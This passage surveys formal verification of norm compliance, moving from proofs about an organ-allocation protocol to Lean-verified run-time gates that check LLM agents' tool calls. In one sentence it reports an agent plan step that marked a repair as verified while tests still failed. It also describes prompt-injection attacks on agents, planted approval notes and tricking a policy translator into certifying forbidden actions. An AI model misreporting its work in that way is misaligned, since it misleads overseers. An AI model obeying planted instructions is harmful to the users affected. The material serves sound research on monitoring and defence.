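Differences in measurement explain part of the gap. Im counts a conversation only if the agent made a change when none was due. Im therefore leaves out permitted changes that the customer never confirmed, but Yu and colleagues count them as violations, and missing confirmations caused 61% of their gate's refusals at the airline. This makes Yu and colleagues' starting figure much higher and its fall much steeper. Measurement cannot explain the whole gap, though. In the experiment by Reddy and colleagues,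 nearly all the improvement came from one rule against ineligible cancellations, which was right all 161 times it fired. (Another of their four rules was right only 5% of the time.) An ineligible cancellation is the typical case of a change made when none was due, so a gate that reliably stopped such cancellations would have shown up in Im's figures.

The most likely explanation is the gates themselves. Im's gate was a small language model that read a shortened record of the conversation, limited to the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. In one retail conversation, the agent drafted a legitimate change to an order. The order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool's reply, so the gate never received it. The gate rejected the change five times, and the system ended the conversation. In another conversation, the shortened record left out the customer's authentication.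 Even the strictest level of control ended only 15 of 540 conversations. At the two levels below it, the agent's write went ahead regardless of the gate's decision.

Im confirmed the fault in two conversations but did not correct it and run the experiment again, so nobody knows how much of the result it explains. The verifier that Yu and colleagues rebuilt suggests a language model can do this job reasonably well if it reads the whole conversation. With GPT-4.1 mini, the gate removed forbidden writes from 11 airline conversations and coincided with new ones in four. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a modest improvement.

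A direct comparison would test the same agent with the compiled rules and with Im's gate, and score each on both measures. Im has released the conversations and the code. Yu and colleagues have published their rules but not the code that evaluates the conditions, so anyone running the comparison would have to rewrite it.

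## Proving that a protocol complies

A proof can cover the cases that benchmarks and replayed conversations leave out. Proving that a protocol complies means showing that no run reaches a state in which a violation condition holds.

In 2004, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues warned that implementing norms is not the same as building a theorem prover (software that finds or checks formal proofs) to test whether protocols comply with them. A proof about an allocation protocol applies only to agents that follow the protocol. An allocator written by someone else may skip a step, so the institution also needs enforcement.

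The proof is still worth having because an agent with a proven protocol does not have to review the norms before each action. In *Verifying Norm Compliancy of Protocols*, a chapter of *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, and Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Boissier, Padget and colleagues, 2006), Aldewereld, Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Meyer argue that agents in heavily regulated fields can become so afraid of breaking a norm that they get little done. Fair enforcement also depends on proven protocols, because if the official protocol itself led to violations, the institution would punish allocators for following its instructions.

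### Norms as statements about violations

A proof needs the norm and the protocol in the same language. Meyer's reduction to dynamic logic, which Vázquez-Salceda used in the 2005 talk, provides one. With V again marking a violation, it translates the three operators as follows:

- `FORBIDDEN(a)` becomes `[a] V`. Every execution of a leads to a violation.
- `OBLIGED(a)` becomes `[not a] V`. Doing anything other than a leads to a violation.
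- `PERMITTED(a)` becomes `¬[a] V`. At least one way of doing a does not lead to a violation.

The logician Alan Ross Anderson had used a similar device for states of affairs in 1958. On his account, a state of affairs ought to hold if its absence necessarily means a violation.

With the marker, the duty to obtain consent before a transplant becomes

`¬done(consent(donor)) → [transplant(hospital, organ, donor, recipient)] V`

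or, in words, if the donor has not consented, any transplant leads to a violation. The talk's own formula for this norm, given earlier, has no marker:

`[transplant(hospital, organ, donor, recipient)] done(consent(donor))`

The first formula defines a breach, and the second describes a system in which no breach occurs. Any protocol that never makes V true satisfies the second formula. If one of its runs contained a transplant without earlier consent, V would be true right after the transplant by the first formula, which contradicts the assumption. So consent comes before every transplant and is still on record afterwards.

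The first formula is not enough to prove that a protocol never reaches V. It gives a condition under which V must be true, but it doesn't make V false in any other state. The proof also needs a rule that V becomes true only when an agent breaks one of the listed norms. Somebody therefore has to close the list of norms, as with the list of things that count as consent. If the list omits a norm, the proof will succeed even for a protocol that breaks that norm.

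### A proof for three steps

The compatibility norm is simple enough for a complete proof. Take a protocol for an organ o and a recipient r:

1. `check(o, r)` ensures that the two are compatible.
2. `assign(o, r)` assigns the organ.
3. `end` stops the protocol.

Let p be the number of the next step, and let C be the set of pairs for which a compatibility check has finished. At the start, p is 1 and V is false. V follows the corrected violation condition from the organ record. It becomes true if an assignment takes place and its pair is not in C, and nothing else changes it.

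The proof uses an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The obvious candidate is "V is false", but it is too weak. Before the assignment, it tells us nothing about C, so C might be empty, in which case the assignment would make V true. The invariant also has to include the reason why the assignment is safe:

`Inv: V is false, and if p = 2 then (o, r) ∈ C`

The proof has four cases.

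- Start: V is false. Since p is 1, the second half of `Inv` does not apply.
- `check(o, r)`: this step adds (o, r) to C, moves p to 2 and leaves V alone, so both halves hold.
- `assign(o, r)`: before this step p is 2, so by `Inv` the pair is in C and the rule leaves V false. Then p moves to 3, where the second half does not apply.
- `end`: this step changes neither V nor C, and p stays at 3.

`Inv` therefore holds at the start and after every step. By induction on the number of steps, it holds in every state of every run, so V is never true. The letters o and r can stand for any organ and any patient, so the same four cases cover a waiting list of any length. The proof assumes that C contains only genuine checks and that the protocol stays at step 1 if the check fails.

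Suppose that recipients sometimes fall ill after the check, so the designer adds a step called `switch`. When p is 2, it replaces r with another patient, r′, and leaves p at 2. The four old cases of the proof still hold, but `switch` adds a fifth. Before the switch, `Inv` guarantees that (o, r) is in C. After it, p is still 2, so `Inv` requires (o, r′) to be in C. Nothing in the protocol has put that pair there, so the proof fails at this step.

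A failed case does not always mean that the protocol is wrong, because a different invariant might work. Here it leads straight to a real violation:

`check(o, r), switch, assign(o, r′)`

The fix is to have `switch` reset p to 1, so that the new patient must also be checked. The second half of `Inv` then does not apply after the switch, and the proof succeeds again.

### The organ donation protocol

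Aldewereld and colleagues applied the same kind of argument to a real protocol that a doctor follows after a patient's death to find out whether organ removal is allowed. The doctor checks the medical criteria and contra-indications and then consults the donor register. If the patient is not registered, the doctor looks for another statement of intent and asks the relatives if there is none. If the death was not natural, the district attorney must also give permission.

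They write the protocol as a small program and label each statement, from `π0` to `π33`. The formula `at π5` means that the statement labelled `π5` is the next to run. Such formulas connect the program to temporal logic with added operators for the past. They adapted the method from work on parallel programs, because traditional methods for sequential programs compare only the input with the output. Those methods can miss a norm broken partway through a run whose result looks fine, such as when an allocator assigns an organ before checking it.

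Each obligation with a deadline also becomes a temporal formula. If the agent acts before the deadline, this norm never produces a violation. If the agent does not, a violation occurs when the deadline passes. The definition thus fixes both when a violation occurs and when it does not. The statement to prove is

`start ∧ □Norms → □¬violation`

where □ means "always". In words, if the protocol starts and the norms apply throughout, there is never a violation. The proof has three stages:

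1. Assume that there is no violation at the start. A protocol that begins after a breach cannot undo it, and such a run would reveal nothing about the protocol's own compliance.
2. Set aside the statements that only test a condition or store a conclusion, since they cannot break a norm. This leaves eleven actions.
3. For each of these actions, show that if there was no violation before it, there is none after it.

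The first action, `π0`, checks the medical criteria. The only norm that concerns it requires a doctor to establish brain death before anyone removes an organ. The order of the program's statements shows that nobody has removed an organ yet, so the doctor fulfils the duty in time and this norm cannot be violated later. There is therefore still no violation after `π0`. The argument for the last action, filling in the donor form, is shorter because no norm concerns it. The whole proof has 111 numbered lines.

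Much of its weight rests on assumptions, three of which already matter at `π0`.

- Checking the criteria counts as certifying death. If a hospital's list of criteria left out the tests for brain death, the proof would still be valid, but its conclusion would not be true of that hospital.
- Whoever is obliged to do something is also permitted to do it. The method treats any action without a permission as forbidden, so without this assumption the required check could itself be a violation. Aldewereld and colleagues adopt it reluctantly, because lawmakers can make mistakes and forbid what they require elsewhere.
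- The deadline arrives at some point. Here the deadline is the removal of an organ, so on a literal reading the result doesn't cover patients whose organs nobody removes. The gap is harmless for this norm, which nobody can break without removing an organ.

Aldewereld and colleagues consider the list of assumptions perhaps more interesting than the proof. That seems right, because a lawyer or doctor who cannot follow the proof's 111 lines can still judge whether the first assumption is true of a particular hospital.

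### Complying by doing nothing

A program that loops forever without acting also passes this test, or very nearly. Aldewereld and colleagues give the example `while True do skip od` and compare it to a person who never breaks traffic law because they never leave home. Similarly, if the designer deletes the check and the assignment from the three-step protocol and keeps only `end`, V stays false in every run, but no patient ever receives an organ.

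Reaching the goal therefore needs a proof of its own. A property such as "V is never true" is a safety property, while one such as "the protocol eventually reaches its goal" is a liveness property. For the donation protocol, the liveness property is

`start ∧ □Norms → ◇(at end ∧ goal)`

where ◇ means "eventually". The goal is not that a donation takes place. It is that the doctor knows, at the end, whether removal is permitted. Otherwise a doctor who correctly found that the relatives had refused would have failed.

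A common way to prove liveness is to find a number that gets smaller with every step and cannot fall below zero. For the three-step protocol, `3 − p` is such a number. It starts at 2, and the check and the assignment each reduce it by 1, so the organ is assigned after two steps. The proof assumes that each step finishes. If the laboratory never returns a result, the protocol waits at step 1 forever, without breaking the compatibility norm.

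The repaired `switch` invalidates this proof because it moves p from 2 back to 1, which increases `3 − p`. The repair made the protocol safe, but it also allows a run to alternate between `check` and `switch` forever, testing one patient after another without ever assigning the organ, while `Inv` holds throughout.

One remedy is to let the protocol switch to each of the other candidates at most once. If n of them have not yet had a turn, the number

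`2n + (3 − p)`

works. A switch lowers n by 1, which takes away 2, and raises `3 − p` by 1, so the total falls by 1. The other two steps also lower it by 1. With five other candidates it starts at 12, so the protocol assigns the organ within 12 steps, provided that every check finishes and finds the pair compatible. To allow for incompatible patients, the designer would have to extend the protocol and widen the goal, for example to "the organ is assigned or no candidate is left".

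### Deriving a protocol from landmarks

So far the protocol came first and the proof second. In another chapter of the volume edited by Boissier and colleagues, Aldewereld, Grossi and colleagues start from the norms and derive a protocol from them. They do this through landmarks, the important states that a protocol must pass through in a certain order. A positive landmark is a state to reach, and a negative landmark is a state to avoid. A norm of the form "A must hold before B" gives two positive landmarks, with A first. A norm of the form "A must never hold" gives one negative landmark. For the running example, the pattern is

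`compatible(o, r) ≤ assigned(o, r)`

The compatibility norm does not require anybody to assign an organ. Including the assignment as a landmark ensures that the protocol achieves something.

Their example concerns two regional police forces that may be investigating the same suspect. An officer in region A cannot simply ask region B about the suspect, because the question would reveal A's investigation, and the suspect may have contacts among corrupt officers. Three norms apply:

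- Officers must know each other's identity before they interact.
- A region must confirm that the other region already knows about a suspect, without leaking what it knows itself, before the two exchange information on that suspect.
- Nobody may share information about people who are not under suspicion.

The first two norms give four positive landmarks, and the third gives a negative one. The designers then fill in the steps between them. To reach the first landmark, the regions exchange digital certificates. To confirm that both know the suspect, they use an existing cryptographic protocol. Region A sends a fingerprint of a piece of information, computed so that nobody can recover the content from it. Region B computes fingerprints of its own information and looks for a match, which it can find only if it already has the same piece. Each side then proves its knowledge by computing a new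 fingerprint that includes a random challenge from the other. They exchange what they know only after these proofs. If someone later finds a better way to prove identity, the designers can replace that part of the protocol without consulting the law again, because the landmarks stay the same.

A protocol passes the basic formal test for compliance if it can reach the states matched to the positive landmarks, at least one of those states is final, and it cannot reach the states matched to negative landmarks. This test is weaker than it looks because it ignores the order of the landmarks, which only a stricter version checks. An allocator's protocol that assigns first and checks afterwards would therefore pass the basic test.

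Even the stricter version requires only one path through the landmarks, so a protocol can pass when other paths skip them. Suppose the organ protocol has a second branch for urgent cases that goes straight to the assignment. The protocol still passes because the path from the check to the assignment exists, although every urgent case breaks the norm. The invariant proof would catch this because it must also cover the urgent branch, where `Inv` fails.

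Vázquez-Salceda hypothesized in the talk that an execution complies if the landmark patterns hold. This version does catch the urgent branch, since an urgent execution reaches the assignment without passing the first landmark. Landmarks are therefore a good guide for designing a protocol and for checking one run of it, but the finished protocol still needs a proof that it complies.

### Searching every state

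Aldewereld and colleagues found theorem proving labour-intensive and were considering model checking instead, in which a program explores every reachable state of a finite model and tests whether a property holds. Esteva and colleagues also searched through an institution's possible dialogues, but they needed to find only one that complied, whereas proving that a protocol complies means showing that every run does.

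Given the faulty version of `switch` and two patients, a model checker would find the run `check, switch, assign` without anyone having to think of an invariant. But the number of possible states grows quickly with the number of patients. A state of the organ protocol consists of the position p, the current recipient, the set of patients already checked, and V. Three patients give at most 3 × 3 × 2³ × 2 = 144 combinations, and 20 patients give at most 3 × 20 × 2²⁰ × 2, or about 126 million. Many of these are unreachable, and model checkers can treat large groups of states together, but each result still covers only the number of patients in the model.

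| | Theorem proving with an invariant | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| State space | Any size, even infinite | Finite, and it grows quickly with the number of agents and objects |
| Human work | Finding the invariant and guiding the proof | Building the model and stating the property |
| If the property fails | A case that does not go through, which may or may not be a real violation | Usually a run that ends in the violation |

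*NORMC*, a model checker for norms that Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes presented in 2012, shows how quickly the number of states grows in a small example. Four researchers at a conference share a printer, two scanners and three computers, and take turns to pick up or release them. Each of the six devices is held by one of the four researchers or by nobody, and it can be any researcher's turn, so there are 5⁶ × 4 = 62,500 states, with 470,596 transitions between them. A fifth researcher would raise the number of states to 6⁶ × 5 = 233,280.

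NORMC can also determine how many agents have to follow a protocol, which a proof about the protocol leaves open. It represents a set of norms as a set of forbidden transitions. For a given group of agents, it deletes the transitions that the norms forbid to members of the group, leaves other agents' transitions in place, and checks whether the system still achieves its objective. If the system achieves its objective whichever two agents ignore the norms, but not whichever three do, the resilience of the norms is two. The number of possible groups doubles with each extra agent, from 16 for four agents to more than a million for 20. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (2009) analyses how hard such questions are to compute.

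Kaźmierczak and colleagues used the tool to find an error in a published case study, which suggests that even experts find examples of this size hard to check by hand. They wrote the tool for teaching and research and left out the standard techniques for compressing large models. The published version also did not generate counterexamples, which are often the most useful output of a model checker for a designer.

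Other work differs mainly in what it assumes about the agents. *Model Checking Normative Agent Organisations*, by Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, presents a framework in which developers write the organisation in a norm-based programming language and the agents in one of several agent languages, then verify the whole system. This suits a company that runs all its own agents, but is less useful to an organ exchange that cannot inspect the hospitals' software. *Formal Frameworks for Verifying Normative Multi-agent Systems* (2016) addresses the exchange's situation, where nobody knows whether the agents will obey the norms or are even aware of them. It proposes two approaches, one based on types of compliance and the other on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to a desired result.

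### Two medical protocols

The most demanding test of these methods used protocols that doctors had written for other doctors. Ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues formalised two of them in the European project Protocure (*Improving medical protocols by formal methods*, 2006), one from the American Academy of Pediatrics on jaundice in healthy newborns and one from the Dutch association of general practitioners on type 2 diabetes. Both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and the team chose them partly for their high quality.

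The team first rewrote each protocol in Asbru, a language for medical plans with conditions, time limits and intentions. The ten pages on jaundice became about 40 plans filling 18 pages. They then translated the plans into parallel programs for KIV, an interactive theorem prover. The translation took much less effort than the rewriting, and they estimated that software could do up to 80% of it.

Most of the errors came to light in the first stage, before anyone had tried to prove anything.

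| Protocol | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

For example, the jaundice protocol refers to a "rapid" rise in bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, without specifying how fast that is. More seriously, the protocol is inconsistent about which babies it covers. It is meant for healthy newborns, and its definition of healthy excludes babies who become jaundiced in their first 24 hours, but it also includes an instruction to measure those babies' bilirubin.

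Ten Teije and colleagues then tried to prove selected properties. One was an intention of the plan for intensive phototherapy, which treats jaundice with light, that bilirubin should fall by at least 1 mg/dl within four to six hours. KIV proved this automatically in more than a thousand steps, after earlier attempts had exposed mistakes in the team's formulation of it. The property was fairly easy to prove because the plan has a condition that aborts it if bilirubin does not fall enough. The proof therefore shows that the plan does not continue when the light fails, which is close to complying by stopping, but it does not show that the light works.

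The other property came from outside, from a set of quality criteria by a different medical body. It allows at most one bilirubin measurement after phototherapy has ended. The jaundice protocol turned out to violate it. If a baby has phototherapy once and then stays under observation for more than 24 hours, the protocol allows two measurements. From the failed attempts, the team worked out three assumptions under which the property does hold:

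- Bilirubin is normal when phototherapy ends.
- The observation lasts less than 24 hours.
- Bilirubin is still normal after the observation.

With these assumptions added, the proof succeeded, again after thousands of steps. Medical experts judged that the assumptions describe most newborns with jaundice. As with the organ donation protocol, the assumptions may be the most useful part of the result, because adding them to the protocol's text would tell doctors when the criterion might not be met.

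Formalising two protocols and proving a handful of properties took more than a person-year. Ten Teije and colleagues expected later projects to need less time, because they believed this was the first attempt to verify medical protocols with mathematical rigour. Three medical experts reviewed a selection of the errors. They considered most of those in the jaundice protocol clinically minor, although one expert thought some were signs of careless design. They judged about half of those in the diabetes protocol to be very serious, and one to be extremely serious.

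## Proving the run-time checker correct

The proof for the three-step organ protocol had one case for the start and one for each step. A language-model agent has no such list of steps. It may propose any tool call in any order, and its next choice may depend on an email it has just read. Researchers have therefore written proofs about the gate, the component that every action has to pass, rather than about the agent.

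The compatibility norm shows why this can work. Suppose an assignment takes effect only if the gate admits it, and the gate admits `assign(o, r)` only if the history already contains a finished check of organ o against recipient r. The invariant "every assignment so far had an earlier check" holds for the empty history. An admitted assignment preserves it because the gate's rule requires the check, other admitted calls add no assignment, and a refused call changes nothing. This proof doesn't depend on how the agent works, but someone still has to prove that the gate's software follows its rule.

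Sankar and colleagues wrote their gate, LEANGUARD, in Lean 4 for this purpose. Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant, in which people write definitions, theorems about them, and proofs. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows. The theorems refer directly to the gate's own code rather than to a simplified model that a programmer later rewrote in another language.

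### From a proposed call to a decision

The agent makes an ordinary tool call, such as a request to refund an order to a certain card, and doesn't write any Lean. The host software intercepts the call. A trusted adapter takes a snapshot of the company's database and derives the facts the policy depends on, such as who owns the order and whether it has been delivered. Text inside a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a planted note that the customer has approved the refund has no effect.

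The gate also records each admitted call before the tool runs. If the connection drops during a refund, the refund already counts as used, so the agent can't send a second one while nobody knows whether the first went through.

A policy consists of permits, requirements and prohibitions. The gate combines those that apply to the call as follows:

`allow ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ nothing fails to evaluate`

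In an organ exchange, a permit could let allocators use `assign`, a requirement could make the compatibility check mandatory, and a prohibition could block any organ the laboratory has marked as infected. By default, the gate refuses any call that lacks a permit, and even a broad permit can't override an unmet requirement or an applicable prohibition.

The last part of the formula deals with missing evidence. If the laboratory's record for a kidney is missing, a NOMOS gate rule prohibiting infected organs would let the assignment through. LEANGUARD distinguishes a condition that is false from one it could not evaluate, and refuses the call in the second case. As a result, technical faults also stop lawful actions. In the main test, an adapter fault involving the precision of prices accounted for 72 of the 1,702 calls that the gate stopped.

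### Looking back through the history

Rules about earlier events use three operators. `PREVIOUS` means a condition held at the preceding relevant event, `ONCE` means a matching event occurred earlier, and `SINCE` means a condition has held continuously since some earlier event. A designer can restrict each operator to a time window, or to events about the same person, conversation or resource.

The compatibility norm becomes a requirement on `assign(o, r)`:

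`ONCE finished(check(o, r))`

The gate evaluates this when the allocator proposes the assignment, so a later check can't help. This avoids the ordering flaw in the organ record.

`ONCE` accepts a check of any age. If a blood transfusion can make a compatibility result out of date, the designer could require that the recipient has had no transfusion since the check. The table compares the operators on some invented histories, restricted to events about o and r.

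| Events before the proposed assignment | `PREVIOUS` check | `ONCE` check | No transfusion `SINCE` check |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | false | false | false |
| check | true | true | true |
| check, letter to the patient | false | true | true |
| check, transfusion | false | true | false |
| check, transfusion, check | true | true | true |

`PREVIOUS` is too strict here, because a letter to the patient would cancel a valid check. Choosing between the other two takes medical knowledge, which a proof about the gate can't provide.

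### What the theorem says

The evaluator that computes these operators could contain mistakes. Sankar and colleagues therefore define the meaning of the policy language a second time, using a Lean library for temporal logic, and prove that the evaluator agrees with this definition for every formula and history.

Leaving out time windows and scopes, the argument for `ONCE` is short. The evaluator works backwards from the newest event:

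`once(empty) = false`

`once(e, h) = p(e) or once(h)`

Here e is the newest event, h is the history before it, and p is the condition. Under the independent definition, the result is "true" exactly when some event in the history satisfies p. The evaluator and the definition both give "false" for the empty history. Suppose they agree on h. When e is added, the evaluator returns "true" exactly when e or some event in h satisfies p, as in the definition. By induction, the two agree on histories of any length.

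The main theorem extends this to the whole decision. For every policy and every situation, if the gate returns "allow", the situation satisfies the policy as independently defined. A company can therefore change its refund rules without proving the evaluator correct again. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so the gate only has to evaluate the rules at run time. A script rejects any theorem that relies on Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

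A gate that refused every call would also satisfy this theorem. The underlying equivalence is stronger, because it also requires the evaluator to return "true" whenever the definition is satisfied. But the policy itself may allow almost nothing, so an experiment is needed to find out how the gate affects an agent's work.

### Five models at the service desk

Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Their formal policies for the three companies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Each model attempted each task once without the gate, once with a gate that reported only that a call had not gone through, and once with a gate that also named the failed rule and gave a hint.

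Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. Of these, 17 lacked a required earlier event, 14 did not fit the current state of the database, and three broke an outright ban (one call falls into two of these groups). The true number may be higher because a replay can't establish whether the customer had consented. With the gate, the agents executed no forbidden calls. That follows from the gate's design, so the gate's effect on task success is more informative.

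| Tasks completed | No gate | Bare refusal | Refusal with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Telecoms | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The overall loss with bare refusals is probably real, but the smaller loss with explanations could be due to chance. Nearly all of the loss comes from the retail tasks. One retail rule, which limits how often an agent may modify an order, is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and stopped 158 calls, so part of the loss may come from how the researchers encoded the policy.

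Explanations reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of refused actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes such a recovery with a different gate. An agent asked for a customer's order details before authenticating the customer, and the gate refused. The agent then looked the customer up by name and postcode and completed the task. In the LEANGUARD test, agents recovered only 9.1% of refused actions even with explanations, though the policy did not allow many of the rest at all.

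### Repairs that come with a proof

Lean can also search for a corrected call itself. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the search can change 70 to 40 and prove that the policy admits the new call. It tries up to 32 candidate edits in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove admissible.

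The search applies only to refusals that a change of argument can fix. For example, changing the amount will not help if the customer has not been authenticated. Of 1,613 policy refusals on τ²-bench, 252 were due to argument values. Lean found a proved repair for 88 of these, in a median time of two milliseconds. Most of the repairs (64) sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and another 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

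Sankar and colleagues ran the search after the conversations had ended, so the agents never received these repairs. In 22 cases, an agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those ended with the task completed. Agents completed the task in only seven of the other 66 cases. This is encouraging, but agents that find the right call may simply be doing better in general.

The proof shows that a repair is allowed, but not that anyone wanted it. If an allocator proposes a patient who hasn't had a compatibility check, the policy would allow a repair that assigns the kidney to another patient who has had one, but no software should make that substitution on its own. The policy's designers therefore have to define which edits preserve the user's intent, and the proof assumes their definition is correct.

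### The cost of a read-only policy

A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents against attackers who either give the agent harmful instructions directly or plant them in text that it will read. For this test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read the customer's own records and public data but gave them no authority to change anything. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks and from 22.3% to 3.8% for indirect ones, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

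The refusals explain almost all of this loss. Agents failed 1,918 legitimate cases with the gate that they had solved without it. In 992 of these, the gate's first refusal blocked a patient registration, and in another 810 it blocked some other change the agent had no authority to make. There were only 13 in which the gate never intervened. In telecoms, where tasks rarely required a change, legitimate success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

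So the problem came from how little the policy allowed, not from the proof or the checking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly found across the field that blocking unsafe actions does not automatically ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem protects a company only if the formal policy matches the written one, the evidence is accurate, and every consequential action passes through the gate. Sankar and colleagues tested how far these assumptions held on τ²-bench by having the largest of the five models flag executed calls that seemed to break the written policy. The model flagged 97 calls across 88 conversations in which the gate had been running and explaining its refusals, and the gate had admitted all 97.

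| Reason for the flag | Calls |
|---|---|
| Doubt about consent, although the gate had a confirmation on record | 38 |
| The gate used a fact that the model did not see | 22 |
| Order in which the agent handled the customer's requests | 14 |
| Transfer to a human colleague | 11 |
| Doubt about consent where the gate required no confirmation | 7 |
| Call that only read data | 3 |
| Other behaviour without a formal rule | 2 |

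Some of these flags were the model's mistakes. For example, it flagged 18 roaming activations that were allowed because the customer's line was abroad. Other flags exposed requirements missing from the formal policy, such as not handing a customer to a human too early. The audit also found false evidence from another language model, which simulated the screen where customers confirm an action. Some of its confirmations were wrong, including one that ignored the customer's payment limit.

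**A faithful policy.** *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes another gate with a core in Lean and gives an example of a missing rule. An agent is supposed to send Alice the public parts of a private report. The policy allows only public text to go to Alice, but unless it also requires the text to come from that report, the agent can send her any public text.

A revision can also introduce mistakes. In another example from Shivakumar and colleagues, one permission lets the agent delete file B once and a second lets it delete file A once. The gate uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and the agent can no longer delete B, which was allowed before. The agent can also delete A twice, which was forbidden. They use Lean to certify revisions that keep every existing workflow intact. Among 51 test revisions,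 the checks certified all 21 that did so and none of the 30 that did not.

A proof about the policy itself can narrow the gap further. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lets a policy's author state a property that should always hold, such as that an agent never obtains secret data, and have Lean prove that the policy preserves it over histories of any length. For example, an organ exchange might have dozens of rules about urgent cases, transfers and withdrawals. A doctor might struggle to review them all but could easily judge the statement "no assignment without an earlier check of the same pair". The proof would then show that the rules preserve this property, but it would not reveal that the doctor had forgotten to ask for a second one.

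Proofs usually assume that the evidence given to the checker is honest. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) presents a Lean-checked model of how agents use approvals, and one of its hypotheses is that whoever issues the approvals is honest. For the compatibility norm, a technician can defeat the gate by recording a test that never took place, even if the gate itself has no errors.

LEANGUARD checks an agent's tool calls, but an agent can also do harm without calling a tool. In the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD had allowed no call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's replies, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis.

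The gate can't predict the effects of some tools. A general shell command can do almost anything on a computer, so LEANGUARD refused such commands 2,728 times in the DTap runs. Sistla and colleagues instead run each command in a disposable copy of the file system, infer its effects from its requests to the operating system, and keep the changes only if the policy allows them. This lets agents do more, but people have to trust the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and the code that infers the effects, as well as Lean.

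### Other things to prove

LEANGUARD's proof covers the gate's decision procedure. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) instead proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which requires a proof for each financial action. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies the plan an agent will follow. VIGIL, the monitor by Li and colleagues, checks the recorded history with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true together.

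| System | What a successful check establishes | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | The gate decides as the formal policy prescribes | When someone builds the policy |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | This action satisfies the formal rules | Before each action |
| Lean4Agent | Each step of a plan receives what it needs | Before the agent starts |
| VIGIL | The history, including the pending call, satisfies the formal rules | Before each call |

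In the Lean-Agent Protocol, a bank might have a rule that no trade may exceed 10% of the day's available capital. If the capital is $2 million and the agent proposes a $150,000 trade, the system uses Lean to prove that 150,000 ≤ 0.1 × 2,000,000, and the trade goes ahead. A $250,000 trade would break the rule, so there is no proof and the system blocks it. An auditor can later recheck the proof for each executed trade. But with more complex rules, Lean might fail to find a proof for a trade that follows them, and the system would block that trade too.

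Rashie presents an architecture and a plan for building it but reports no experiments. The figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of its access language Cedar, which evaluated requests against a Lean model and did not search for proofs. The paper promises a system "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations", but its security analysis contradicts this. A language model translates the bank's policy into Lean, and an attacker who gets the model to map a forbidden action to a permitted term will receive a valid proof for a violation.

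Lean4Agent treats an agent's plan as a graph of steps, each with conditions that must hold before it and conditions it should establish. Lean then verifies that earlier steps establish what each later step needs. For example, a plan would fail if its assignment step needed a compatibility result that no earlier step produced. This resembles a proof about a protocol. It assumes that the language model carries out each step correctly whenever that step's starting conditions hold, which an institution can't assume of agents it did not build.

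Wang and colleagues use the method mainly to help agents succeed, not to enforce norms. On 50 hard programming problems, five models solved an average of 58.27% with plans that had passed verification and 43.47% with plans that had failed it. On 100 questions about research papers, the figures were 36.60% and 27.53%. They tested only three passing and three failing plans for each kind of task, so one unusually good or bad plan could have changed the averages considerably.

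After a run, the system also checks whether each step did what it was supposed to do. In one case, it traced a failed program repair to a step that had marked the repair as verified while tests were still failing. Some of these checks use Lean or ordinary code, but others rely on a language model's judgement.

VIGIL turns the events so far and the pending call into a list of facts. Suppose the first event is a check of a kidney against patient A, and the pending call assigns the same kidney to patient B. For this call, the compatibility norm requires an earlier check of the kidney against B. The facts and this requirement can't both be true, so the solver reports a contradiction. It also identifies the smallest set of conditions that causes the contradiction, which the monitor uses to trace the problem to the assignment.

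The solver treats anything missing from the record as not having happened. This suits the compatibility norm, since a missing check then blocks the assignment, but it is riskier for prohibitions. If a rule forbids transfers to a certain account and a call lacks the account field, VIGIL treats the condition as false and the prohibition doesn't apply. LEANGUARD would refuse the call if its rule needed that field.

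VIGIL also depends more on translation at run time. A language model drafts the formal rules using the actions and values from the particular run, whereas people reviewed LEANGUARD's rules before the experiment. In one false alarm, a rule about bulk calendar changes lost the word "bulk" in translation, and the monitor flagged an agent for moving a single appointment. Li and colleagues define precisely how a formal rule becomes a question for the solver, but they do not give a machine-checked proof that their roughly 7,000 lines of Python implement the definition. A mistake in that code could therefore let a forbidden call through even if the rule and the record were both correct. LEANGUARD's theorem addresses this kind of failure.
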